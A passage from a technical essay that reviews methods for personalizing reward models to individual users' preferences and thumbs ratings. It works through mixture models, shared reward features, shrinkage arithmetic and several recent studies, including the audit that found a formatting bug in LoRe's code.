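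A small test on real people gave weak results. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) used comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They trained a 1.3-billion-parameter language model together with a short code for each of 21 annotators. They then divided the annotators into two groups by similarity of code and trained a reward model for each group. The pooled model predicted 52.1% of held-out choices correctly, and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

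All three figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing, and they have no error bars. The groups may also be partly noise. Shashidhar and colleagues represent each annotator with a code of eight numbers, and the highest similarity they report between two annotators is a cosine of 0.80. Twenty-one random codes of that length would include, on average, about one pair that similar. They call their work preliminary, which seems right.

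### Letting the data set the number of groups

Both versions require the developer to choose K. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, avoid this by linking individual users instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit a separate vector to each user's comparisons.
2. Calculate a radius around each vector that very probably contains the user's true vector.
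3. Link two users if the distance between their vectors is less than a threshold minus the sum of their two radii.
4. Refit each user's vector on their own comparisons together with those of everyone linked to them.

The radius depends on the direction of taste about which the user's data contain the least information. A thousand comparisons between answers that differ only in length would leave the radius large, because they contain no information about the user's taste in jokes.

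Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and two users' vectors are 0.2 apart. If both radii are 0.1, the method links the users because the distance is below 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.3. If one radius is 0.25 instead, the distance has to be below 0.15, so the method doesn't link them. This rule prevents the method from mixing the data of users who only look alike, but it also leaves new users with very few ratings unlinked, although they would benefit most from other people's data.

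The developer has to choose the threshold instead of K. A higher threshold adds data, which reduces noise, but it also includes data from people with different tastes. Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the lost reward that accounts for both effects.

They also describe how to choose further questions for a particular user. At each step, the system picks the prompt and pair of responses whose difference in features lies most in the directions that the existing data cover worst. If only one direction is poorly covered, such a question can in theory be worth as much as d ordinary comparisons, where d is the length of the preference vector. With thumbs ratings, the system would ask the user to rate a single response whose features are poorly covered.

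Liu and colleagues measured the method's decision loss on 40 simulated users in 8 groups and on Reddit annotators who had each made more than 1,000 comparisons. With about 400 comparisons per Reddit annotator, the loss was close to zero, 86% lower than with separate vectors and 83% lower than with one pooled vector. On simulated users, the loss was 95% lower than with the pooled vector but only 3.4% lower than with separate vectors.

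The Reddit figures are less impressive than they look because the annotators' true preferences are unknown. Liu and colleagues estimated the ideal choices by fitting a model to the full dataset, so a loss near zero means only that the method came close to that model, which could itself describe the annotators poorly.

When the method started with 20% of the data, adding 500 chosen questions gave a 57.5% lower loss on the Reddit data and an 18% lower loss on the simulated data than adding 500 random ones.

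### A test with good and bad labels

The closest of these tests to thumbs ratings comes from robotics. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents PREC, a method for devices such as powered exoskeletons. Kim, Lee and colleagues want a small number of groups because a manufacturer may have to validate every separately trained controller before people can use it, which is hardly feasible with one controller per user.

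In PREC, users label short recordings of a robot's movement as good or bad. A neural network first learns features of the movements without labels, by predicting how the robot's state changes from one moment to the next. PREC then freezes this network and trains K small scoring networks on top of it, one per group. The probability that group k labels a recording good is σ of the average score its network gives to the moments in the recording. The training objective is binary cross-entropy, as for thumbs ratings.

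The loop follows EM with hard assignment, except for one change that Kim and colleagues call a leak. A user's labels count fully toward the group that fits them best and with a weight of 0.05 toward every other group. With 30 users, a group of six gets a sixth of its training weight from outsiders, while a group of one gets 59%. The leak keeps very small groups from overfitting to a few labels, but it also pulls the vector for a genuine minority of one or two people strongly toward everyone else's taste.

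Kim and colleagues tested PREC on four simulated robots with 30 scripted users. Each user judged movements by their own weighting of three qualities, such as stability and energy efficiency, and gave 50 labels in the clustering test. The silhouette score measured the quality of the groups. It approaches 1 when users are much closer to members of their own group than to the nearest other group.

| Number of groups | Best method that fits users separately and then groups them | PREC |
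|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

Unlike PREC, the methods in the middle column had access to the three true qualities. They still did badly with five groups because 50 labels give a poor estimate of one person's taste, and errors in those estimates carry over into the groups. PREC pools the labels of similar users while forming the groups.

Controllers trained on scores learned for three or five groups of users gave higher average satisfaction than controllers trained on one pooled score or on a separate score for each user. The worst-off 30% of users also did better, and both results largely held when random errors changed 16% or 28% of the labels.

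The advantage of grouping users depended on how many labels each user gave, which Kim and colleagues varied from 10 to 500 on one of the robots. With 10 to 50 labels, groups did much better than separate scores, but with 500, separate scores gave the highest average satisfaction. The pooled score did surprisingly well for the worst-off users when labels were few, but fell behind sharply between 100 and 500 labels. One explanation is that with very little data, a rough average is a safer choice for an unusual user than a badly estimated group.

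This is evidence that EM can work with yes-or-no labels, but the scripted users were simpler than real people. They all used the same cut-off between good and bad, so leniency never varied separately from taste. They also judged by three qualities, far fewer than people probably use when they rate a chatbot's replies.

### Shared directions with personal weights

Groups force everyone in them to share a vector. A more flexible design gives each person a vector but restricts it to combinations of a few shared directions:

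$$r_u(x,y)=\varphi(x,y)^\top V\,w_u$$

Here φ(x, y) is the embedding, with D entries. V is a table of D rows and d columns, and each column is a preference vector that all users share. The list w_u contains user u's d weights, so the user's full preference vector is Vw_u. If D is 4,096 and d is 8, each user has 8 weights instead of 4,096. A model of user groups is the special case in which each user has a weight of 1 on one column and 0 on the rest.

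During training, the system fits V and all users' weights together, and usually adjusts the network that computes φ too. When a new user arrives, it freezes everything except that user's weights. The products of φ with the columns of V are then d known features for each response, so fitting the weights is ordinary logistic regression, where any local optimum is also a global one.

Park and colleagues prove that this reduces the data a newcomer must provide. Their upper bound on the lost reward has two parts. The first shrinks as users overall provide more judgements, because these improve the shared features. The second shrinks only as the newcomer provides more, and is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of the newcomer's judgements. To make this second part equally small, a newcomer with 8 weights needs about one five-hundredth as many judgements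 as one with 4,096.

For thumbs ratings, the model also needs the personal intercept a_u to account for the user's leniency. Suppose the two features are technical depth and jokes, and a new user starts with the population's average weights of 1 and 0 and an intercept of 0. The chatbot sends a technical answer with a joke, so both features equal 1. The model predicts a thumbs-up with probability σ(1) = 0.73, but the user gives a thumbs-down. A gradient step of size 0.5 lowers both weights and the intercept by 0.37, because one rating isn't enough to tell whether the user dislikes technical depth, jokes or the chatbot's replies in general.

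The next answer is technical without a joke, and the user approves it. The weight for depth rises to 0.85 and the intercept to −0.15, while the weight for jokes stays at −0.37. After two ratings, the model attributes the disapproval mostly to the joke. A pairwise comparison between the two answers would have identified the joke as the cause immediately, because the depth and the intercept would have cancelled out.

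### How well reward features adapt

Barreto and colleagues call their version of this design a reward-feature model. They replaced the last layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google, with d outputs, one for each shared feature. They trained the whole network on comparisons labelled with the rater's identity.

The main experiment used synthetic raters, who each liked or disliked each of 13 measurable properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs. The model received only the raters' choices and had to learn useful features from them. The researchers then measured how well it predicted the choices of 500 new raters.

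With 32 features and 10 comparisons from each new rater, the model was right about 70% of the time. Ten comparisons are too few to determine 32 weights, so many weightings would have fitted them equally well, but the features were evidently good enough for even a rough fit to help. Accuracy was higher with 30 comparisons and rose only slightly beyond that.

As a control in the same experiment, Barreto and colleagues took an ordinary pooled reward model and refitted only its last layer to each new rater. This did no better than the unchanged model. Training on pooled judgements had apparently discarded the features on which raters disagreed, and reweighting the remaining features for each rater could not recover them. A developer who wants to personalize later therefore needs to keep rater identities during the original training.

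GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better than chance with the ten comparisons in the prompt. Newer models might well do better, although a preference about the number of adverbs is an odd thing to infer from examples.

The researchers also used the reward-feature model to choose among up to 40 responses to each prompt. With 30 comparisons per new rater, its choices beat the pooled model's more often as the number of candidates grew. In a third experiment, 8 or 10 existing reward models simulated the users. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases after 50 comparisons, but the researchers had first removed the examples on which two or fewer raters disagreed with the majority.

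Their theory bounds the gap between a model's error on the training data and its error on the whole population. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is tightest when as many raters as possible each make one comparison. This doesn't mean that one comparison per person is enough to learn anyone's weights.

### Weights that can't be negative

LoRe (low-rank reward modeling, 2025) uses the same formula but requires each user's weights to be zero or more and add up to 1, so every user's vector is a blend of the shared ones. Weights of 0.93 and 0.07 mean that the user's taste is itself a mixture. In a mixture model, the same numbers would be the probabilities that the user belongs to each of two groups, and more ratings should resolve that uncertainty.

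The restriction protects against wild estimates when a user has few ratings, but it also limits which disagreements between users the model can represent. Suppose one shared direction scores jokes positively. A user who loves jokes can have a weight of 1 on it, but the weight for a user who hates jokes can't go below 0, which means indifference. To represent both users, the model needs a second direction that scores jokes negatively.

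Weights that can be positive or negative avoid this. In Barreto and colleagues' experiment, a rater can like or dislike each of 13 properties, and such weights need only 13 directions to represent those preferences. With non-negative weights, the simplest solution uses 26 directions, a positive and a negative one for each property, and the minimum is 14. Whether LoRe's directions include the necessary opposites depends on its training. Later researchers failed to reproduce its published accuracy.

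### Codes computed from a user's ratings

Variational preference learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces personal weights with a code z. One neural network, the encoder, reads a user's judgements and produces a mean and a spread for the code. A second network scores responses with the code as an extra input, so z can change the score in ways that no weighted sum can. Training maximizes

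$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q_u}\big[\log P(\text{judgements of } u\mid z)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_u\,\|\,p\big)$$

Here q_u is the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for user u, and p is a standard distribution shared by all users. KL measures how far apart the two distributions are, and β sets the weight of this penalty. The penalty keeps q_u close to p unless a different distribution fits the user's judgements sufficiently better.

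For a code with a single number, a standard normal prior (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and β = 1, moving a user to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.82. If the model previously gave even odds on a rating, predicting it better can gain at most log 2, or 0.69. One such rating therefore can't offset this penalty, but two can. The penalty can also be too strong. If the scoring network already predicts fairly well without the code, all users may end up with nearly the same code, and the model becomes a pooled reward model again.

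When a new rating arrives, the system reruns the encoder on the user's longer list of ratings. This takes no further training, and it works for people who weren't in the original data. A simpler design stores a trainable code for each user in a table, but a new user has no entry until the system trains one.

Poddar and colleagues designed their method for comparisons, so Kim and colleagues converted it to good and bad labels to test it against PREC. They replaced the Bradley–Terry probability with σ of a single recording's score, and gave the encoder each recording with its label instead of pairs of responses. With 50 to 100 labels per user, the converted method produced less satisfaction than PREC with three or five groups. Kim and colleagues think this is too few labels to determine the code well. That is plausible, but their changes to the method, which included removing parts of it, may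 also have contributed to the result.

The extra flexibility hasn't clearly helped on comparisons. Barreto and colleagues tried to repeat Poddar and colleagues' protocol on a dataset of chatbot responses, and their reward-feature model scored 61.6%, against a published 61.5% for variational preference learning. Both figures are for new responses judged by users in the training data, so they don't show how well either method adapts to new users.

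Another way to add flexibility is a mixture of experts. The model contains several scoring networks rₖ, called experts, and a further network called a gate, which decides how much each expert counts:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k g_k\,r_k(x,y)$$

In a sparse version, the gate sets all but a few of the gₖ to zero, so the model can have many experts without running them all. The gate's input matters more than the number of experts. If the gate receives only the prompt, one expert may specialize in code and another in poetry, but two users who ask the same question still get the same scores. The experts can represent people who disagree only if the gate also receives something about the user, such as a user code or past ratings. A new rating then changes the gate's output but not the experts.

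### What thumbs ratings require

Most of these methods started with comparisons, and the conversion to thumbs ratings is short. In place of the difference between two responses' features, the model uses the features of the one response that the user rated, and it adds the general and personal intercepts:

$$\sigma\big((\varphi_1-\varphi_2)^\top Vw_u\big)\quad\longrightarrow\quad\sigma\big(\varphi^\top Vw_u+b+a_u\big)$$

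The same replacement works for a group's vector or for a score that depends on a code.

Without a personal intercept, a model can assign users to groups based on leniency rather than taste. This is why the lenient user who approved everything looked almost certain to belong to group 1. If the model can raise that user's intercept, both groups explain the ratings equally well, and the membership goes back toward 0.60. This is the right result because approving everything reveals nothing about a person's taste. Methods that link similar users should likewise exclude the intercept when they measure the distance between vectors, or they will group lenient people together.

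A developer who trains on comparisons and then applies the result to thumbs ratings still has to collect some thumbs ratings from each user to set a_u, because comparisons don't fix a zero point.

Unlike the methods above, P3L does not need annotator identities, but any method that works without them is limited by what can be learned from anonymous ratings.

### How the methods respond to new tastes

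The methods also differ in what they can do when users develop tastes absent from the training data. The table includes MM for contrast.

| Method | Number of vectors | Judgements per user in tests | Can groups or vectors appear or vanish after training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREC and other mixture models | K, which the developer sets | 10 to 500 good or bad labels | No, but users can change groups |
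| Linked users (Liu and colleagues) | depends on the threshold | 100 to 1,000 comparisons | Yes, when the system recalculates the links |
| Reward features (Barreto and colleagues) | one per user, built from d shared directions | 10 to 50 comparisons from a new user | No, but a user's weights can change |
| Variational codes | one code per user | 50 to 100 labels in Kim and colleagues' version | No, but a user's code can change |
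| MM | depends on the feedback | 500 rated pages | Yes, after a single rating |

Suppose a chatbot starts answering aloud, and some users hate long spoken answers. A mixture model would assign these users to the closest existing group, even if the fit is poor. A reward-feature model could adapt if one of its directions happened to capture spoken length, but otherwise no choice of weights would help. The developer of either model would then have to notice that predictions had become worse for some users and retrain with an additional group or direction.

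Adding a new group of chatbot users requires much more evidence than adding a new vector in MM, because a single surprising thumbs-down may be a slip or a complaint about one bad answer. A developer might sensibly add a group only when several users' ratings differ from the predictions in the same direction, which again requires knowing which user gave each rating.

MM is the only user-level method in the table that gives one person several vectors. With the others, someone who wants short programs and long stories gets a single membership, list of weights or code for both. The prompt can help if the shared features already distinguish length in programs from length in stories. If they don't, the developer could give each user a separate membership for each topic, but that would divide the user's ratings among the topics. A person with 50 ratings spread evenly over five topics would have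 10 for each, the smallest number that Kim and colleagues tried.

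## The case for one shared vector, and the tests on real preference data

When a person has given only ten ratings on a topic, a system usually predicts their taste better from the average over all users than from their own ratings. This is the main statistical argument for one shared vector. One vector can also favor different qualities for different prompts, because it is applied to features that depend on the prompt. Both arguments weaken if people's tastes differ widely and in lasting ways. Researchers have recently tested real users for such differences.

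### What one scoring function can represent

The single-vector profiles that MM beat averaged unrelated interests because their features were fixed word counts. A deep reward model takes the prompt and the response together as input, so its features can depend on the topic. For the user who wants short programs and long stories, a single vector can give length in programs a negative weight and length in stories a positive one, without averaging the two preferences. Training can create such features if they help predict the ratings.

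Pooling can even capture some differences between people. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that a model trained on everyone's preferences can learn tastes that go with particular kinds of prompt. If programmers like terse answers, students like long explanations, and the two groups ask different questions, the model can serve both without knowing who is asking. It fails when two people send similar prompts but want different answers.

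Extra vectors add little when only the prompt selects among them. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) compared one scoring vector with a mixture of 20 experts, in which a gate sets weights that depend only on the prompt. Both used features from the same frozen reward model. On a large general set of comparisons, the single vector predicted 83.5% of held-out choices and the mixture 84.8%. On a smaller dataset with five experts, the figures were 70.7% and 72.9%, but the gate weighted the experts almost equally on every prompt, so they weren't representing separate interests. With added penalties that made the experts specialize, the mixture's accuracy was 83.8% on the large dataset and 70.2% on the smaller one, about the same as with one vector.

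Barreto and colleagues give a theoretical argument for one vector. If all users have the same preferences, a model that distinguishes between them can't have lower error than one that doesn't, and it may need more training data to do as well. If users firmly disagree, the benefit of knowing who is choosing can outweigh this disadvantage, as in the 51/49 game.

### How many ratings it takes to beat the average

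For one type of reply, such as an answer with a joke in it, let p_u be the probability that user u approves. Across users, these probabilities have mean μ and standard deviation τ. With enough users, the system can estimate μ almost exactly, and predicting μ for every user's p_u gives a mean squared error of τ².

Alternatively, the system can use the share of thumbs-ups among the user's own n ratings. One yes-or-no rating has variance p_u(1 − p_u), and the average of this over users is μ(1 − μ) − τ². The user's own share therefore has a mean squared error of (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/n, which is below τ² once

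$$n>\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2}{\tau^2}$$

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.24/0.01 = 24. A user's own record becomes the better guide only after the user has rated about 25 replies of that one type.

The system can also combine the two, giving weight α to the user's own share and 1 − α to the population's average. The mean squared error is then 0.24α²/n + 0.01(1 − α)², and setting its derivative to zero gives

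$$\alpha=\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.24/n}=\frac{n}{n+24}$$

At 10 ratings, α is 0.29. This is partial pooling, which also pulls estimates of leniency toward the average. The table gives the root mean squared error for each approach.

| Ratings from the user | Weight on the user's own share | Error using only the user's ratings | Error using only the population | Error of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
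| 1 | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 24 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

This is an argument against fitting each person separately, not against making small personal corrections to a shared vector. Combining the shared vector with personal corrections always gives the lowest expected error if τ is known. But with ten ratings, the correction only lowers the error from 0.10 to 0.08, and overestimating τ can increase the error. If the true τ is 0.03 and the system uses 0.1, the error after ten ratings is 0.05, compared with 0.03 if it had ignored the person's ratings.

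The break-even point falls from about 100 ratings when the spread τ is 0.05 to about 5 when τ is 0.2. In the running example, where users approve response A with probability 0.9 or 0.1, the spread is 0.39, and a single rating already beats the population average. Examples with sharply opposed groups therefore make personal vectors look very useful, but they can't show how much real users differ.

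### Separating the shared direction from the personal ones

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, designed a method to measure how much personal vectors add. It starts from LoRe's shared directions V and splits each user's weights on them into two parts:

$$w_u=\bar w+\delta_u,\qquad r_u(x,y)=\varphi(x,y)^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u)$$

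The part w̄ is the same for everyone, so Vw̄ is the aggregate vector, and δ_u is user u's departure from w̄. Unlike LoRe's weights, these can be negative.

Training fits V, w̄ and every δ_u together by maximizing the probability of the users' recorded comparisons while penalizing long vectors. Like the shrinkage above, the penalty on Vδ_u keeps each person's vector close to the shared one unless their comparisons justify moving it away. After training, Eldagla and colleagues set every δ_u to zero and check whether held-out accuracy falls.

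Eldagla and colleagues applied this to two datasets that record who made each judgement. In one, PRISM, 1,500 people from 75 countries wrote their own prompts and rated responses from up to four models on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They then continued the conversation with the model they rated highest and rated two more responses at each turn. Eldagla and colleagues used 1,029 of these participants, with a median of 15 held-out pairs each.

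Community Alignment covers about 15,000 people in five countries. Eldagla and colleagues kept English data from people with at least 50 usable comparisons and sampled 200 of these people, whose median number of comparisons was 225. Restricting the sample to English may have removed some cultural disagreement.

Eldagla and colleagues took the embeddings from Skywork, a publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters, which they didn't train further. On Community Alignment, Skywork's own scores predicted 64.0% of held-out choices. The new method raised that accuracy by 3.0 ± 0.4 percentage points. All of the improvement came from the shared direction, since the personal terms contributed −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

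On a single split of PRISM, the shared direction raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%. A direction fitted to one user predicted that user's choices no better than a direction fitted to another user.

An overly strong penalty on the personal terms could have caused this result, but removing the penalty didn't help (−0.0012 ± 0.0024). Restricting the Community Alignment test to the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons, or to the 37 with at least 250, didn't help either. Accuracy varied by only about 0.2 percentage points between runs, so an average gain of one point would have been easy to see. A gain confined to a few people could have gone unnoticed, because if 1% of users gained 20 points each, the average would rise by only 0.2 points.

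Eldagla and colleagues also tried adapting to new users by fitting V and w̄ to data from 140 people in Community Alignment, then learning only δ_u for each of 60 others.

| Comparisons from each new user | Accuracy of the shared direction | Accuracy with personal terms | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
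| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The loss at five comparisons is within the noise, but none of the four results favors personal terms. The shrinkage calculation predicts this when the true spread of tastes is smaller than the system assumes.

The shared direction, by contrast, worked well on people it had not been fitted to, beating Skywork's own scores by 2.9 points on the 60 new users. Eldagla and colleagues also split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted a direction to each. One half's direction predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the other half's own direction.

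However, the direction didn't transfer between datasets. The PRISM direction scored 59.8% on Community Alignment, below Skywork's 63.6% on the same split. This may be because the people differed, but the prompts or responses may also explain it, since PRISM's models had instructions to stay under 50 words.

### Whether the method could have missed personal tastes

A null result is informative only if the method can detect personal tastes when they exist. In the first of two tests of this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 synthetic users who each liked some of ten qualities and disliked others, and had them all judge responses from the same pool. One shared direction predicted 52% of the users' held-out choices, while directions fitted to each user separately predicted 91%.

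In the other test, they used the real response pairs from PRISM. They removed any existing preference along one direction of the embedding and planted an artificial one that was positive for one group of users and negative for another. With 15 pairs per user, accuracy rose from 0.54 without the planted preference to 0.83 with it. PRISM's small amount of data per person is therefore enough to detect some kinds of personal preference.

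But the planted taste was very strong. Even at its weakest non-zero setting, it was half as long as a typical difference between two embeddings. The embeddings have 4,096 entries, so if real differences were spread evenly over all directions, any one direction would typically account for about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the length, and the planted taste would be about 32 times as strong as an ordinary one. This comparison is rough because real differences aren't spread evenly. Still, a series of much weaker tastes would have been a more useful control. The synthetic users were also unrealistically easy to model, because they never contradicted themselves and because Eldagla and colleagues dropped the pairs to which a user was almost indifferent.

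A more serious doubt is whether Skywork's embedding captures the features on which real people disagree. Neither control can test this, because both plant tastes as directions in that embedding. The embedding may well miss some of these features, because fitting personal weights on Skywork's frozen features is close to the control in which Barreto and colleagues refitted only the last layer of a pooled model and gained nothing. Training the whole network on Community Alignment with the users' identities would better test whether personal tastes are missing from the data or only from the features.

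Eldagla and colleagues caution that their null result concerns what their method can recover, not whether individual preferences exist. They used only two datasets and one source of embeddings, and their personal terms are linear. Even with synthetic users, the method matched only about half of them to their own planted tastes.

### The formatting error in LoRe's code

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, had reported better results than one pooled reward model. It divided 1,286 PRISM participants equally into training users and new users. LoRe's overall accuracy was 71.0%, compared with 62.5% for the pooled model and 58.0% for the original pretrained one. For new users, LoRe led the pooled model by 10 points.

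The 10-point gain is surprisingly large because the new users supplied fewer than four comparisons each on average. In the thumbs calculation above, four ratings would get a weight of only 0.14. Such a gain from so little data would suggest that people's tastes differ greatly and that four choices are enough to show how they differ.

Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, so the rejected responses reached the reward model with brackets and quotation marks around them. A model could identify the chosen response from this formatting alone, in both the training and held-out data, without learning anything about the user's preferences.

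With this error, Eldagla and colleagues measured a held-out accuracy of about 0.98. After they formatted both responses identically and discarded 151 turns that had no rejected response, accuracy fell to about 0.59, no better than the pretrained reward model. They also corrected the code that had taken the pretrained model's "reward direction" from an unrelated internal layer.

The 0.98 is far above the 71.0% that Bose and colleagues published, so the rerun doesn't exactly reproduce the original experiment. But Eldagla and colleagues report that the LoRe team confirmed in private correspondence that the preprocessing error affected the published numbers. The PRISM result shouldn't count as evidence for personal vectors unless someone reproduces it with corrected code.

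The audit doesn't cover LoRe's test on Reddit post summaries judged by 40 real annotators. Bose and colleagues reported 65.6% for LoRe and 60.0% for a pooled model when each training annotator supplied 100 comparisons. With 150 comparisons each, LoRe's lead halved, at 66.5% to 63.7%. LoRe's gain here is more plausible than its gain on PRISM, partly because each new annotator supplied 50 comparisons, but it also needs an independent rerun.

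LoRe also did badly on Community Alignment, scoring 3.2 points below Skywork. It overfitted severely, fitting 99.5% of the training comparisons but predicting only about 61% of the held-out ones. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to LoRe, because Eldagla and colleagues tuned the penalties of their own method but ran LoRe without its penalty for moving away from the pretrained reward direction. They call this the most favorable setting for LoRe, but LoRe scored below the pretrained model, so staying closer to that model might have helped.

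### PRISM participants judge personalized models

Kirk and colleagues tested personalization on the people it was meant for. Two years after PRISM, they invited its participants back, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, without further training.
- The same model after DPO on everyone's PRISM preferences.
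- The same model after DPO with a learned code for each participant, built as a weighted mix of shared codes.
- A Llama model that received a description of the participant in its prompt.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the pooled model 4.33 points above plain Llama and the model with personal codes 5.78 points above it. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from pooled training, and the personal codes added 1.46 points. That gain is statistically significant, but the difference in how often participants ranked each model first is not (p = 0.31). Putting a description in the prompt lowered ratings to 3.61 points below plain Llama, largely because the replies were shorter.

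Reply length doesn't fully explain the small personal gain. Participants strongly favored longer replies, with each additional 100 characters in the first reply multiplying the odds of choosing it by 1.57. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the model with personal codes kept a significant advantage over plain Llama on all three measures, while the pooled model lost more of its advantage. This is probably the best evidence from PRISM for a personal component, though the component is small. The method also adjusts the whole language model, so unlike Reward Basis Decomposition, it doesn't depend on frozen features.

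Limited training data may have kept the gain small, since PRISM participants held only a few conversations each. The shrinkage calculation predicts roughly this result from so few judgements, unless tastes differ dramatically.

The study also has some evidence on whether preferences last. When participants saw the descriptions of ideal AI behavior they had written in 2023, 92.0% agreed that these still reflected their preferences. That probably overstates stability a little, because agreeing with your own old statement is easier than writing the same one again. Nearly half edited their descriptions, though usually not by much.

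Their judgements of particular conversations were less consistent. Participants rated the four conversations in each trial and then ranked them, and the top-rated model was also the top-ranked one only 68.8% of the time. Over all pairs of models, the ratings and rankings agreed just under 80% of the time. So when a reward model predicts only two thirds of someone's choices, some of its errors probably come from noise that no personal vector could remove.

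### Where personal models helped

Personalization looks much better when users disagree strongly. In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three sets of pairwise comparisons. For each set, they measured how often users disagreed and how often a majority vote matched each user's choice.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% dissent | Agreement between the majority vote and each user |
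|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models acting as users | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 human annotators | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

The gap between the best and worst methods reached 36% when users disagreed strongly. The most accurate method combined a shared model with a learned code for each user, and did up to 6% better than training a separate reward model for each user. Separate models were second best, and did well for the unusual user in Personal-LLM, who agreed with the majority vote only 33% of the time. The pooled model failed for that user, and the method with user codes helped only partly.

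P-SOUPS and Personal-LLM are synthetic, however, and their users never contradict themselves. P-SOUPS also has opposing preferences by design. On the Reddit summaries, the only one of the three sets with human judgements, almost all the methods performed about equally well. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the limited room for improvement. They estimate that people repeat their own choices at most 90% of the time, and that a perfect prediction of the majority vote would match these annotators 81% to 87% of the time. A personal model could therefore gain at most 3 to 9 points.

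Personalizing a reward model can also make it worse at things every user needs. When Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model on one user's comparisons at a time, its accuracy on general tests of safety and reasoning fell by up to 20%. This happened with the two synthetic datasets but not with the Reddit summaries. They compared the result with the original reward model, not with one fine-tuned on the same users' pooled comparisons, so some of the damage may come from training on synthetic preferences rather than from personalization. A shared vector with a limited personal correction would probably be safer than a separate model for each user, because it limits how far one person's ratings can override what the model has learned about harmful answers.

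Wang and colleagues also found a large benefit from specialized experts when tastes conflict. They tested seven qualities on a dataset in which the better response depends on which quality the judge cares about. A single scoring vector was right 45% of the time overall. It was right 86% of the time when the judge cared about factual accuracy but 19% when the judge cared about originality, because it had learned to prefer the less original answer. The specialized experts scored 46% before adaptation and 72% after Wang and colleagues refitted the gate with 50 comparisons for each quality. Ordinary experts reached only 53%.

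The specialized experts had shown no advantage on ordinary comparisons, so several vectors can help a system adapt to unusual preferences even when they don't improve its average accuracy. But these were 50 consistent examples of a single quality, whereas a real person's first 50 ratings would reflect several qualities and include some noise. On Personal-LLM, where each simulated user's preferences combine those of several reward models, adaptation raised the specialized experts' accuracy by only 2.5 points and lowered the ordinary experts' accuracy by 0.7.

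Some results with real users also favor personalization more than those on PRISM and Community Alignment do. On Chatbot Arena, Xu and colleagues' method beat a pooled reward model by about three points after 12 comparisons from each new user. Chen et al.'s *PAL* reports 36% higher accuracy for new annotators on the Reddit summaries, but the baseline is the previous best personalization method, not a pooled model. Bose and colleagues later tested PAL on data from the same source, with 150 comparisons per training annotator, and found it almost level with the pooled model for new annotators, at 63.8% against 64.3%.

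The evidence from real users so far suggests that personal terms improve predictions by between zero and a few percentage points on average. Much larger gains come mainly from simulated users with opposing tastes. A developer should therefore start from the shared vector and use personal terms only if they improve held-out predictions. However, an average over users can hide a minority whom the shared vector serves badly.

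### Repeating the test with thumbs ratings

Eldagla and colleagues analyzed both datasets as comparisons, so their null result doesn't yet apply to thumbs ratings. Running the same analysis on thumbs ratings could be misleading, because those ratings also reflect how lenient each rater is.

In the earlier example of users who share one taste but differ in leniency, half approve any response with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.3. A shared score predicts a thumbs-up every time and is right 60% of the time. A model with a term for each user's leniency predicts thumbs-ups for the lenient half and thumbs-downs for the strict half, and is right 80% of the time. Personalization appears to add 20 points of accuracy, even though every user should still get the same answer.

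A fair test would therefore give every user a personal intercept from the start. The baseline would be a shared vector with these intercepts, and the question would be whether adding δ_u improves its predictions:

$$\sigma\big(\varphi^\top V\bar w+b+a_u\big)\quad\text{against}\quad\sigma\big(\varphi^\top V(\bar w+\delta_u)+b+a_u\big)$$

PRISM could support a first version of this test, because its participants rated each response on a scale before researchers turned the ratings into comparisons. A researcher could count every rating above some cut-off as a thumbs-up. The result would be an approximation, since participants rated several responses to the same prompt and may have marked an adequate one down because a better one was available. They also rated responses as part of a paid study, whereas a chatbot's users choose which replies to rate.

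## Chatbots trained on thumbs ratings

Meta and OpenAI have published accounts of training chatbots on ratings that ordinary users chose to leave, and both had problems. Using several preference vectors instead of one would have helped only if the problems came from pooling ratings from people who want different things.

### Hearts in Meta's chatbot

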